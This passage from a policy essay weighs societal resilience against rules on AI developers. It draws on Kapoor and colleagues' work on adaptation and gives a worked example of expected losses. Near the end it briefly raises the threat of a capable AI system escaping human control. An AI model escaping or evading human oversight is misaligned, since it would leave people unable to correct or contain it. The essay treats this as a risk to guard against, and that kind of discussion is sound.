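All of these rules try to influence a few developers, but another possibility is to prepare everyone else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a nonprofit research group that will study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will come more slowly because they depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

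Kapoor and colleagues distance themselves from two other views. Some people, including many AI chief executives and some of their fiercest critics, assume that superintelligence will sweep institutions aside, so little matters except how fast it arrives. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. In their medical example, an optimist expects AI to cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for example by simulating some of it on computers. The FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that such reforms should improve testing methods instead of just hurrying officials.

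Resilience is especially attractive when regulators know little, because nobody has to work out in advance which model is dangerous. A hospital that updates its software and keeps good backups is safer from hackers whatever model they use, including a foreign one or one that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), warning that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a handful of models, so that one failure could do more damage.

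If better defences halved the damage from the accident in the main example, the expected loss would fall by 500 million dollars even if the developer did nothing. The two-month delay would then prevent only 300 million dollars of expected harm, the same amount it costs. Good defences can therefore weaken the case for slowing developers down.

But hospitals, banks and taxpayers would pay for those defences rather than the developer, unless the government charged developers for them. Many defences, such as monitoring for new diseases, are also public goods that need collective funding. They also take time to put in place. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly within a year or two, most hospitals will not have replaced their old computers by then.

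Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to measure it. In their first tests, AI agents were asked to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which matters because one round of rejections can't show how long institutions have to adapt.

Defences are weakest against the worst cases. Better ventilation and faster vaccines would reduce deaths from an engineered virus, but it is much less clear what would protect society from a very capable AI system that had escaped human control. Resilience also depends on some of the same rules as the other approaches. The 2025 essay recommends incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, because a hospital can't defend itself against a kind of attack that only the developer knows about.
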